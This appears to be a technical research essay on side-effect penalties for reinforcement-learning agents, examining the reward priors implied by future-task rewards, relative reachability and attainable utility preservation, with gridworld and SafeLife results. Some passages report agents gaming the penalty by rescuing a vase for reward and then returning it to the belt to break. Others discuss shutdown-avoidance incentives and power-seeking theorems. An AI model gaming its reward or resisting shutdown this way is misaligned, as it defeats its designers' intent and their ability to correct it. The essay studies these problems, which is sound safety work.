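A uniform prior over state-indicator rewards amounts to believing that, after the current task, the person will ask for exactly one more thing. The request will be a complete state of the world, including where the robot stands and which way up every cup is, and every state is equally likely to be requested. The interaction ends once the agent has fulfilled the request. Every other state is worth zero to the person, even one that differs from the request by a single cup, and no state has negative value.

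Under this belief, people are as likely to ask for any given state with the vase broken as for any given state with it intact. The robot still has a reason to go around the vase, but only because it can break an intact vase if asked and cannot mend a broken one. Amodei and colleagues wanted a prior under which random changes are usually bad, but this one does not assume that the current state is better than any other.

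If we ignore discounting and chance, average attainable value is the share of all states that the agent can still reach, and the expected loss from an action is the share that the action makes unreachable.

The method does not require future tasks to be drawn uniformly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could learn the distribution of tasks from people. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) describes robot planners that anticipate later tasks, some of which use a language model to predict them.

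### Why the theorem fits only approximately

The agent in Theorem 2.9 weighs average attainable value against mean reward, whereas the future-task agent weighs it against $r$, the reward for the current task. Turner and colleagues do not say how else the future-task method differs from their theorem.

The largest difference concerns the current task. With $N$ states, the uniform prior gives every state a mean reward of $1/N$, so an agent in the game would have no current task. It would go to whichever state leaves the most other states within easy reach, and wait there. By contrast, the future-task agent knows what the person wants now and is unsure only about what comes next. Designers could try to remove this difference by adding $r$ to every reward function in the prior. The mean reward would then be $r$ plus a constant, but the agent would also keep collecting $r$ after the correction,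 which would change the attainable values.

A future task also gives its reward only once. In the game, a state-indicator reward is given at every step the agent spends in the state, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a state where the agent can stay is worth 100 times as much as one it can only pass through. If nothing in the world moves unless the agent does, the agent can stay in any state, so the factor is the same for all goals and amounts to a change in $\beta$, which the designers choose freely. But on a moving conveyor belt, the two rewards rank states differently.

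The timing also differs, because the agent in the game cannot influence when the correction comes, whereas the future-task agent brings on the next task by finishing the current one. The factor $D(s)$ limits what the agent can gain from controlling the timing. An agent that idles forever in a non-terminal state receives $(1-\gamma)\beta$ times the state's average attainable value at each step. The discounted sum of these rewards is $\beta$ times that value, the same as the agent would get if the task ended there.

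Finally, the discount factors cannot match. Krakovna and colleagues use the same $\gamma$ before and after the switch, but the theorem requires $(1-p)\gamma$ before and $\gamma$ after. These are equal only if $p$ is zero, in which case the correction never happens.

### Certainty that the person wants everything put back

An older method rewards the agent for remaining able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this reversibility reward is the future-task reward with all the probability on one task, returning to the starting state, so that $F(1) = 1$. This amounts to assuming with certainty that people will next ask the agent to put everything back exactly as it was.

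The known weakness of the reversibility reward follows from that belief. An agent that has to make an omelette must break an egg, and then it can never completely restore the kitchen. Its reversibility reward is now zero, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. The fire would make no difference to somebody who cared only about complete restoration.

Under the uniform prior, the starting state is one goal among many, and the fire removes many goals that the broken egg left in place. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that their method penalises every side effect that the reversibility reward penalises. This is true without discounting, because an agent can never reach a state later that it could not already reach at the start, but it can fail with discounting. Suppose a one-way door leads from the starting state to a hall, and 20 rooms are each one step from the hall. With $\gamma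 = 0.9$, the discounted values of all reachable states add up to $1 + 0.9 + 20 \times 0.81 = 18.1$ at the start and $1 + 20 \times 0.9 = 19$ in the hall. The agent therefore gains by going through the door, although it can never return to the starting state.

The uniform prior also makes the penalty fairly insensitive to the size of a side effect. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) objected that reversibility penalises an agent equally for breaking one vase or a hundred, and they proposed a measure that averages over all states instead. But suppose a room has 100 vases that the robot can break and cannot mend. A request for a complete state specifies one of $2^{100}$ patterns of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase rules out half of the patterns, and each further vase rules out half of those left. The penalty for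 breaking all 100 is therefore slightly less than twice the penalty for breaking one, whereas a person who valued each vase separately would make it 100 times as large.

### Whether complex wishes break down into single states

Krakovna and colleagues defend their narrow range of tasks by arguing that more complex ones "can often be decomposed into such simple tasks". In their example, an agent that avoids breaking two different vases can later do a job that needs both. The argument holds for this example because each goal is a whole world state. Some goals have both vases intact, and an agent that breaks either vase can no longer reach those goals.

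Many wishes, though, are about what the robot does over time rather than which state it reaches. A person may want the robot to visit two rooms one after the other, to keep a greenhouse warm, or never to enter the nursery.

Suppose a robot could be on landing A or landing B. Each landing opens onto two rooms, and the door to each room locks for good behind the robot. The two rooms off landing B are also joined by a connecting door, so the robot can move between them in one step. From either landing, the robot can reach three states: the landing itself and two rooms, each one step away. The discounted values add up to $1 + 2\gamma$ in both cases, so the future-task reward rates the landings as equal. But a person who wants both rooms inspected can have that only if the robot starts from landing B.

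The example needs two different pairs of rooms. If both landings could lead to the same two world states, the robot's chances of getting from one state to the other would not depend on which landing it had come from, because a complete world state determines everything that can happen next.

The general reason lies in how attainable value depends on reward. Any reward function on states is a weighted sum of state-indicator rewards, with the reward of each state as its weight. Rewards therefore always decompose, but attainable values do not. If the weights $w_i$ are not negative,

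$$V_{\sum_i w_i R_i}(s) = \max_\pi \sum_i w_i V^\pi_{R_i}(s) \;\leq\; \sum_i w_i \max_\pi V^\pi_{R_i}(s) = \sum_i w_i V_{R_i}(s).$$

The same inequality makes it worthwhile to learn the true reward before acting, but here a single policy for all the rewards is on the left side.

A function with this property is convex, meaning that its value at a mixture is never more than the mixture of its values. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that attainable value is convex in the weights. Turner's thesis derives the result from attainable value being a maximum of linear functions, but mistakenly calls the property concavity.

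On the landings, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for the first visit to each room, the separate values add up to 1.8 from either landing. The combined task is worth 0.9 from landing A and $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ from landing B. The future-task reward is thus an upper limit on what the agent could earn from a combination of goals. Low separate values mean that the combined value is also low, but high separate values guarantee very little about it.

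*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same difficulty for behaviour. A rat has one best route for collecting a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the large piece and a small pink one. A rat that averaged the two routes might walk straight to the large piece and miss both small ones.

Upkeep raises a similar problem. If a future task gives its reward once, when a greenhouse reaches the right temperature, the robot earns the same reward whether it can maintain that temperature or only reach it for a moment. A person growing tomatoes in the greenhouse needs the temperature to be maintained.

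The future-task reward counts the ability to reach the nursery as an advantage, as it does for any other place. Being able to reach it doesn't mean the robot can also stay out. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) show in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* that the value attainable for a negated reward is at least the negative of the value attainable for the original reward, and can be much higher. A robot on a conveyor belt that ends in the nursery and a robot free to move outside the door can both get in, but only the second can avoid it.

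The uniform prior can also underestimate how likely a person is to be satisfied when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot gets one throw to land a newspaper on a table, and the newspaper is equally likely to end up in any of 100 positions. A person who is happy with any of them is certain to be satisfied. Under the uniform prior, however, each position is a separate request, which the robot has a 1% chance of fulfilling. According to a bound from Adamczyk and colleagues, the value of reaching any one of several goals is at least that of the best single goal, and in this example it is 100 times as high.

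A wider reward prior could include sums, lasting rewards and negative rewards, and Theorem 2.9 would still apply, but it could not represent some wishes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be picked out by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a robot drives down two streets every day, and its owner does not mind which side it keeps to as long as it is the same side on both. A reward function has to score each street separately, so the totals for left-left and right-right add up to the same number as the totals for left-right and right-left. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones.

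### How finely to describe the world

A prior that treats all states as equally likely depends on what counts as one state. Suppose a broken vase can lie in 1,000 distinguishable arrangements of shards, and the robot can sweep the shards from any arrangement into any other. With the vase intact, the robot can reach 1,001 states. Breaking the vase makes only the intact state unreachable, so the expected loss without discounting is 1/1001. If the designers instead describe all the arrangements as one state, "broken", there are only two states and the expected loss is 1/2. The change in description alone makes the loss about 500 times as large.

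The robot's skills also affect the count. If it could choose how the vase falls but could not move the shards afterwards, breaking the vase would make 1,000 of the 1,001 states unreachable. Most of these would be arrangements of shards that nobody is ever likely to ask for.

Merging the shard arrangements into one state has the same effect as keeping them separate and giving each a probability of 1/2000, with the remaining half on the intact vase. Choosing how to describe the states therefore has the same effect as choosing a prior. The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another, has the same problem. Philosophers have long objected that its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

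In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Victoria Krakovna whether reaching a state in the real world would mean putting every air molecule back in its place. She answered that states should be described using variables that matter to people, at a much higher level than molecules, and that the description should be "as coarse as possible" while still capturing differences in what people value. For someone who prefers green vases to red ones, the description would have to include colour. She also doubted that an impact measure could be useful without any information about human preferences, and said this information could go into the choice of description and the weights on different goals.

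This is a sensible answer, but designers have to know roughly what people care about before the uniform prior becomes reasonable. Krakovna hoped that an agent would pick up suitable features while learning to do household tasks for people. Lindner and colleagues see a problem with relying on coarse features, because a more advanced system may benefit from changing its own features to predict the world better, and its designers would then lose control of how fine they are. The implicit prior would change with the features, even if the formula stayed the same.

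Coarser goals would also solve the problem of the 100 vases. If each goal concerned just one vase, whole or broken, there would be 200 goals, and each broken vase would lower the reward by 1/200. But such goals bring back the simple counterexample that complete states ruled out. Suppose that the kitchen and the study are equally far from the hall, and that a goal specifies only which room the robot is in. A robot in the hall can reach either room whether it has enough charge for one trip or two, so the future-task reward is the same in both cases, although only the robot with enough charge for two trips can go to both rooms. Including the battery's charge in each goal would distinguish the two cases again, but it would also add more states that nobody cares about for their own sake.

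### Paying only for what would have been possible anyway

The basic future-task reward gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in a world with two states, which we can picture as food on a table and food eaten. If the agent does nothing, the food is soon gone for good, but the agent can also keep it where it is. They show that keeping it pays whenever

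$$F(\text{food on table}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{food eaten}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds unless the agent assigns the second request at least 100 times the probability of the first. Under the uniform prior, the agent takes the food away from the diner.

An agent that believed the uniform prior would be right to stop somebody from eating the food. It believes that somebody may soon ask for the food, and its prior gives no special weight to the person who wants to eat it now. A better prior would be one remedy, but Krakovna and colleagues keep the uniform prior and change the reward for completing a task.

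In the new version, the agent imagines a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. Both agents then attempt the future task, each from its own state, and the task pays only when both have reached the goal. Whichever arrives first has to wait. If the agent needs $n$ steps from its state $s$, and the reference agent needs $n'$ steps from its state $s'$, then in a world without chance the task is worth

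$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min\left(V_i(s), V_i(s')\right).$$

For the robot that has crossed the room with the vase intact, the shelf job is worth 0.729 and the charging point 0.9. The reference robot is still on square A, where each is worth 0.729. The basic average is 0.81, but the capped average is 0.729 because being closer to the charging point no longer counts. If the robot has broken the vase, the basic average is 0.45 and the capped average is 0.36. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the average by the same amount in both versions.

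Relative reachability, the measure from the 2018 paper, leads to the same behaviour as the capped future-task reward in worlds without chance. It averages $\max(0, V_i(s') - V_i(s))$ over all goal states, so it penalises any loss of reach compared with the baseline and ignores gains. This equals $V_i(s') - \min(V_i(s), V_i(s'))$, and the agent cannot affect $V_i(s')$ if the reference agent has been idle from the start. In that case, minimising the penalty also maximises the capped reward. Krakovna said on AXRP that she found it reassuring to arrive at nearly the same formula by considering future tasks, since relative reachability had originally seemed rather ad hoc.

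With the cap, however, the derivation no longer covers the method. In Proposition 3.3, Turner and colleagues subtract the baseline, so it cancels out of every comparison between policies. The cap puts the baseline inside a minimum, where it does not cancel, and changing it can change the agent's behavior. The reward for a state now depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the same room with the same vase in it can earn different rewards.

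We could restore the formal match by letting the true reward depend on both the actual state and the imaginary one. The person would then have to value a result only if it would also have been possible with an idle robot. Suppose the robot catches a falling vase and the vase's owner later asks for flowers in it. The capped task gives no reward for the flowers because the idle robot would have let the vase break, but hardly anyone who wants flowers would consider them worthless for that reason.

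In one of the 2018 experiments, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Agents trained on relative reachability with the inaction baseline and discounting took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. They did so because states with a broken vase are slightly quicker to reach once the vase is broken, and the cap removes any value from having it whole. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this incentive in the 2020 paper and suggest rewarding every state in which the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

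Krakovna and colleagues instead justify the cap by arguing that a bad outcome the agent did not cause is not a side effect of its actions. This principle is about responsibility, and it does not follow from uncertainty about what people want, because a person cannot use a broken vase no matter who broke it.

The baseline is also hard to choose. The 2018 paper favoured one that starts from the previous state at every step, which removes the reason to put the vase back. The 2020 paper rejects this baseline, using the example of a robot that leaves the house to go shopping. Once the robot opens the door, doing nothing means leaving it open, and the wind will knock over a vase inside. A baseline that starts with the door open already includes the broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. A baseline that runs from the beginning, when the door was still shut, gives the robot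 a reason to close it. But Krakovna said on AXRP that such a baseline becomes less relevant over time, as the world in which the agent has always been idle grows less like the real one.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in an environment without chance, an agent with no current task can do no better than follow the baseline policy. Chance can restore the incentive to interfere. Suppose that a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten, independently in the real world and in the imaginary one. Ignoring discounting, a task that needs the vase is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ on average to an idle agent and 0.9 to an agent that keeps the visitor out. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the two agents under the same chance events, which is possible in a simulation that reuses its random numbers, but they do not know how to do it elsewhere.

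### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions in small grids, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal such as a coin.

In *Sushi*, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can knock the dish off the belt while heading for the goal. In *Vase*, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In *Box*, a box blocks the way, and the agent can either push it down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. In *Soko-coin*, the agent has to collect two or three coins with an equal number of boxes in the way, and it can save time by pushing boxes where it can never retrieve them.

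The agents learned by trial and error, most of them over 50,000 episodes. For each method, the researchers used the largest $\beta$ that still let the agent do its task. The exact agents stored separate values for every state and goal. Others used a small neural network to estimate the value of a goal from a state, an approach that could scale to larger worlds. The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (elsewhere) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes.

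| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

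The uniform prior and the reversibility prior lead to different behavior in Box and Soko-coin. In both environments, the agent can't restore the starting state after completing its task. Even the careful push in Box leaves the agent on the far side of the box, unable to move it back, and in Soko-coin, collected coins disappear. The reversibility agent therefore loses its whole bonus whatever it does, so it takes the fastest route and traps every box. The future-task agent goes around the boxes because many of its possible goals require them to be somewhere else.

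The reversibility agent's perfect score in Sushi is misleading. The belt moves after every action, so the agent can never return to the starting state and has no bonus to lose. Krakovna described this on AXRP as an artefact of the environment. The basic future-task agent interferes every time, as the uniform prior implies. Adding the baseline stops the interference.

These results support the uniform prior, but in environments that suit it. A state in these grids consists of little more than the positions of the agent, the boxes and the coins, so the designers had already left out details like shards and air molecules. Every side effect they counted was also a permanent loss of reachable states, which is what the method measures. No environment tested whether the agent could still complete a sequence of jobs, keep a process running or avoid a place.

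Krakovna and colleagues estimated the future-task reward from samples of ten tasks instead of averaging over every possible state. They trained the network on goals from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited, so what the network learned about possible requests depended partly on where the agent had gone.

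## What randomly drawn auxiliary rewards assume people will want

In their gridworld experiments with AUP, Turner and colleagues drew a new set of random auxiliary rewards (30 by default) for each trial. Each reward assigned every state a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This procedure defines a probability distribution over reward functions, so we can treat it as a reward prior and ask what an agent with that prior would believe, even though Turner and colleagues did not mean it to describe what people want.

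### Every state is worth one half on average

The agent would believe that a person's opinion of one state gives no clue to their opinion of any other. Two kitchens that differ only in the position of a teaspoon get unrelated rewards, and so do an intact kitchen and a burnt one. In their work on power, Turner and colleagues note that this reward distribution has maximum entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond rewards lying between 0 and 1.

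In a world with many states, however, drawing each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution is a strong assumption about what the person wants. A single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.29, but the average of a million draws has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. If the vase is whole in a million states and broken in another million, the agent is practically certain that the person has no general preference for whole vases. It expects the person to prefer some individual states to others, with the preferred states spread evenly across both groups.

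Under this prior, the mean reward is ½ in every state, so the agent would have no current task, as with state-indicator rewards. It would also have to assume that the designers' instructions are no evidence of what they want.

Designers could again add the proxy reward to every reward function in the prior, so that the true reward is the proxy reward plus random noise in each state, centred on zero. As before, this changes the attainable values, which AUP computes for the noise alone. Suppose the robot can stay on square C and collect a proxy reward of 1 at every step, with a proxy reward of 0 elsewhere, and the noise lies between −½ and ½, a range as wide as the one AUP uses. The reward is then at least ½ in any state with the robot on C and at most ½ in any other state. Staying on C is therefore at least as good as settling anywhere else, whatever the noise, so other places to settle add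 nothing to the robot's average attainable value. The repaired prior supports caution about those places only if the designers think the error in their proxy reward could differ between states by more than the proxy reward for staying on C.

Like the state-indicator prior, the uniform prior does not include Amodei and colleagues' assumption that the world already suits people fairly well. In AUP, any such assumption has to come from the baseline. Turner and colleagues connect each baseline they tested with an assumption about how the world comes to be favourable to the correct reward. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was favourable before the agent did anything. The inaction baseline assumes that it would have become or stayed favourable had the agent never acted. AUP's own baseline, a no-op from the current state, assumes that people and other processes keep readjusting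 the world in response to the agent. On AXRP, Turner agreed that comparison with inaction gives the agent "a little bit of information" about the true goal.

### Close substitutes and irreplaceable states

What the uniform prior does contain is a view about options. Suppose the agent can go to any of $n$ states in one step and stay there for good. Once it knows the true reward, it will pick the best of them. The highest of $n$ independent draws is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $x^n$, so on average the agent collects

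$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

per step. The values of ½ and ⅔ for POWER in the earlier examples are the cases $n=1$ and $n=2$. Turner and colleagues prove that no state can have more POWER than the average of the highest reward in the whole world, and that a state reaches this limit if the agent can go from it to any state in one step and remain there.

With state-indicator rewards, the corresponding figure is the fraction of all states where the agent can settle. The table compares the two priors in a world of 100 states.

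| States in which the agent can settle | Independent uniform rewards | State-indicator rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.01 |

An agent that goes from 100 options to 50 loses about 1% of its expected reward under the uniform prior and half of it under the state-indicator prior. Under the uniform prior, the best of $n$ states beats the runner-up by only $1/(n+1)$ on average, so an agent that loses its favourite out of 100 can still have something almost as good. Under the state-indicator prior, the person wants only one state, and no other state can replace it.

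In the earlier room with 100 vases, when $k$ vases are whole, the robot can choose among $2^k$ patterns of whole and broken vases. If we ignore everything else in the room, the average attainable value per step is $2^k/(2^k+1)$. Breaking the first 90 vases lowers it by 0.001 in total, and breaking the last ten lowers it by 0.499. Under the state-indicator prior, nearly all the loss comes from breaking the first few vases instead.

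The difference between the priors comes from how picky people are assumed to be. Under the uniform prior, a person would give one state in ten a reward above 0.9. That is a high proportion if each state is a complete description of a house and most of them describe a mess. Rewards can be independent across states and still be high much less often. Suppose each state is independently worth 1 with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise nothing. The average attainable value with $n$ options is then $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it is 0.095 for 100 options and 0.049 for 50, so losing half the options again removes about half the value. The uniform prior suits a person who needs any pint of milk, and the state-indicator prior suits a person who wants one particular photograph. Most people are flexible about some things and particular about others, and neither prior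 can represent that.

AUP can still protect things with uniformly drawn rewards, because in the gridworlds a detour lowers the agent's return by less than the penalty for losing options. Suppose that pushing a crate into a corner reduces the number of states in which the agent can settle from 40 to 20. Average attainable value falls by 2.4%, which gives a penalty of 0.016 at the default weight of 0.67. Going around the crate takes two extra steps, which lower the return by only 0.008 at the default $\gamma$ of 0.996, so the agent takes the detour. If the same push reduced the number of states from 1,000 to 500, the penalty would be about 0.0007 and the agent would push. The uniform prior therefore gives less protection as the world grows, if the other settings stay the same.

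### The 2018 version and its simplicity weights

AUP did not start out with random draws. In Turner's first version, from 2018, the auxiliary set contained every computable utility function, meaning every one that a computer program can calculate. These functions score the agent's history of actions and observations between 0 and 1, and they all give 0 if somebody has switched the agent off. The penalty for an action was

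$$\sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_u(\text{inaction})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Q_u(\text{action})\right]\Big|$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the length of the description of $u$ in bits, and $Q_u$ is how well the agent could do on $u$ over a fixed period afterwards.

Each additional bit in a function's description halves its weight. If no complete program in the programming language is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, and Turner's proof that the penalty cannot exceed 1 depends on this. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a probability distribution, so the 2018 penalty formally contains a simplicity prior, under which a wish is more probable the shorter its description.

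The prior is hard to defend as a belief about what people want. A short program might reward the agent for repeating one action forever, which the agent can do equally well whether or not a vase is broken. A program that captured what a household wants would be very long. If it needs 1,000 more bits than the short one, its weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{1000}$, and even a complete loss to the household would not noticeably change the sum. The prior also hardly favours the present state of the world, since a few extra bits turn a program that rewards some condition into one that penalises it.

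Turner did not expect most of the weight in a random set of goals to fall on human wishes, but suspected that this would not matter. Almost any goal takes resources and freedom to act, so a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to achieve a random set of goals would also penalize changes in its power. Turner considered using a single auxiliary utility function that equals 1 as long as the agent has not been switched off. This function was meant to measure power and is not a plausible guess at what people want.

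The formula is also impossible to compute, because it ranges over infinitely many programs. Turner used state-indicator rewards in the accompanying gridworld experiments. The independent uniform rewards first appeared in the 2019 paper.

### Five random rewards in a gridworld

In 2019, Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary rewards in their gridworlds. In *Options*, a gridworld that resembles *Box*, the agent learned its attainable values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. More auxiliary rewards led to fewer side effects without making the agent worse at its task, and five random rewards were enough for good behaviour.

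The result surprised them. They argued that if attainable values for different rewards were unrelated, finding a reward that resembled "don't have side effects" would take an enormous number of random draws. They concluded that the values must be correlated, as when going hiking takes someone further from the airport, or reading a paper leaves less time for woodworking.

However, a random reward does not have to resemble a rule against side effects to help detect them. Suppose that a push into the corner removes half of the states in which the agent could settle. Each random reward has a ½ probability of having its best state in the lost half, in which case its attainable value falls. The probability that this happens to none of the five rewards is only 1/32, so five draws are enough to detect damage on this scale, even though each has a different best state.

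If the push removes one state in 100, five draws have about a 5% chance of detecting the loss. That chance is the same whether the lost state is a trivial rearrangement of crates or the only one the person cares about. With so few draws, AUP reliably detects damage that affects a large share of all possible goals, but it usually misses damage to a specific one.

### A single auxiliary reward in SafeLife

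The gridworlds had dozens of states, so a small random sample might have worked only because there was little to sample. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced much harder environments and noted that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it there. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread through a whole pattern, and there are billions of possible states.

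In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave agents two kinds of task in these worlds. Three "append" tasks rewarded the agent for creating grey cells in marked places, and one "prune" task rewarded it for removing red cells. Green cells also grew in the worlds but did not affect the task reward. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted.

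The researchers could not reuse the independent uniform rewards. Those rewards give every state a separate random number, so an agent can't use one state's reward to predict a similar state's, and learning the attainable values would have taken far too much experience. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained an autoencoder on what it saw. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed the whole screen into one number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning its attainable values for this reward, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

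The table compares these agents with agents trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The researchers trained most agents on sets of eight randomly generated environments and tested them on those same environments.

| Task | Task reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Append, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Append, more green cells | lower | 63% |
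| Append, with random events | 111% of the reward without AUP | 39% |
| Prune | about the same | 75% |

The results vary a good deal between randomly generated sets of environments. In a separate series of runs on the easy append task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Every AUP setting in that series still had fewer side effects than no penalty, whether the agent trained on eight environments or on a new one in every episode.

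Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder auxiliary reward, a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a coarse version of the screen. It removed 48% of the side effects in the task with random events but only a few in the others. The choice of auxiliary reward matters, although the autoencoder may do better because its reward is easier for the agent to learn, rather than because it is closer to what people want. A third method penalised every cell that differed from its starting value. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in the prune task and in the append task with more green cells, but it also earned less task reward. It usually earned no reward when random events kept changing the world.

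Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one, which the researchers could not explain. If the rewards are read as samples from a prior, adding more should give a better estimate of the average over that prior. But the experiment tells us little about whether a wider range of goals would help, because it kept the autoencoder's output at a single number. By the paper's description, each auxiliary reward was then that same number, or at most a rescaled copy of it, so the agents with eight auxiliary rewards had eight separately trained networks for essentially one goal.

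### Correlated abilities

Turner and colleagues explain the SafeLife result by arguing that destroying patterns probably lowers attainable value for a wide range of rewards, and that anything with this broad effect will often lower it for a single randomly drawn reward too. They inferred this correlation from how well the agents behaved and did not measure it directly.

A short calculation shows where such a correlation would come from. Draw two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ independently from the same prior, and compare their attainable values across all the states of a world. The covariance is positive if the states that are good for pursuing one reward tend to be good for pursuing the other. To compute it, we take each state's deviation from the average state under $R_1$, multiply it by the deviation under $R_2$, and average over states. Because the draws are independent, averaging over all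 possible pairs of rewards replaces both deviations with that of the average attainable value, $V_{\mathcal{D}}$. The product becomes a square, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{R_1,R_2}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_s\big(V_{R_1}(s),\,V_{R_2}(s)\big)\Big] = \operatorname{Var}_s\big(V_{\mathcal{D}}(s)\big).$$

So attainable values for unrelated rewards correlate, on average, exactly to the extent that some states are better than others for pursuing goals in general. States differ greatly in this respect in a world with dead ends and broken equipment. As Turner said on AXRP, an agent that dies can achieve neither of two goals, and one that becomes faster probably gets better at both. In the gridworlds, all auxiliary rewards are positive and stop when the episode ends, so the attainable value of even one auxiliary reward depends on whether the agent can continue.

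Turner also described a world where this fails. The agent moves through a regular branching tree, choosing a branch at every step, and can never go back. Each branch leads to equally many places, so under the uniform prior they all have the same average attainable value, and the covariance between them is zero. An agent that picks a branch to suit one random reward does no better than chance on another. But each choice closes off half of the remaining places, and the true reward may depend on which half.

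### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 there was no formal explanation of why random goals work, and that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* was an attempt to find one. Its theorems are about which states are useful for many different goals, though the paper is better known for its bearing on whether advanced AI would resist being switched off.

Suppose an agent can enter a dead end or a hall with two rooms, and will stay forever in the dead end or one of the rooms. Take any reward function that gives these three places different values. Those values can be assigned to the places in six ways, and the six resulting reward functions are called an orbit. The dead end has the highest value in two of them and a room does in the other four, so the hall is the better choice for two thirds of the orbit. With $n$ rooms the share is $n/(n+1)$.

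Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most reward priors, and at least as many reward functions favor going to it as favor going to the second. "Most" means at least half of every orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound to three quarters for one small example, and shows that the share grows as the environment contains more copies of the smaller set of options. The paper suggests that only one reward function in a million may make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

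These theorems support part of the explanation for AUP's success. They show that states differ in how useful they are for goals in general, and that these differences depend more on the structure of the world than on the exact prior. By the covariance formula, such differences produce a positive correlation. But the theorems do not establish how strong the correlation is in any given world, and the power paper still describes a strong correlation as speculative.

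A statement about most of an orbit, the set of reshuffled versions of a reward function, doesn't guarantee anything about the true reward. It applies to a person's actual wishes only if those wishes are no more likely than any reshuffled version of them. But reshuffling can swap the reward for a tidy kitchen with the reward for a heap of rubble, and people prefer the tidy kitchen. Similarly, someone who wants the robot to switch itself off at night has a reward function in the minority for which that dead end is best.

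### A sample of wishes or a gauge of ability

There are two possible explanations for AUP's success with so few auxiliary rewards. The rewards may be a sample of what people could want, which AUP uses to estimate an expected loss. Or they may measure the agent's general ability, just as a thermometer placed anywhere in a room gives a fair idea of the room's temperature.

In his thesis, Turner hopes that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the correct one. This requires only that the two abilities be correlated, so the random goals do not have to be goals that anyone might have.

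The SafeLife results make the sampling account very hard to defend. If the single auxiliary reward used there were a reward prior, the agent would be certain that people want a high output from one particular neural network. Nobody believes that, and an agent certain of it could learn nothing from a later correction. Yet AUP left fewer side effects in all four tasks. Earlier versions of AUP used all computable utility functions, state-indicator rewards and independent uniform rewards. As priors, these differ on almost everything, including whether losing half of one's options is a 1% or a 50% loss, yet the state-indicator and uniform versions both kept a gridworld agent from trapping a crate in a corner.

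The gauge account explains this easily, and it also allows a weaker connection with priors. Average attainable value under a prior that favours no particular state is a measure of general ability. When an action damages the agent's ability to do nearly anything, an agent with almost any broad prior would expect a loss, and attainable value will fall for almost any auxiliary reward. In such cases AUP can approximate expected loss without anyone having to specify the right prior, so its success there is not evidence that the uniform prior is better than the alternatives.

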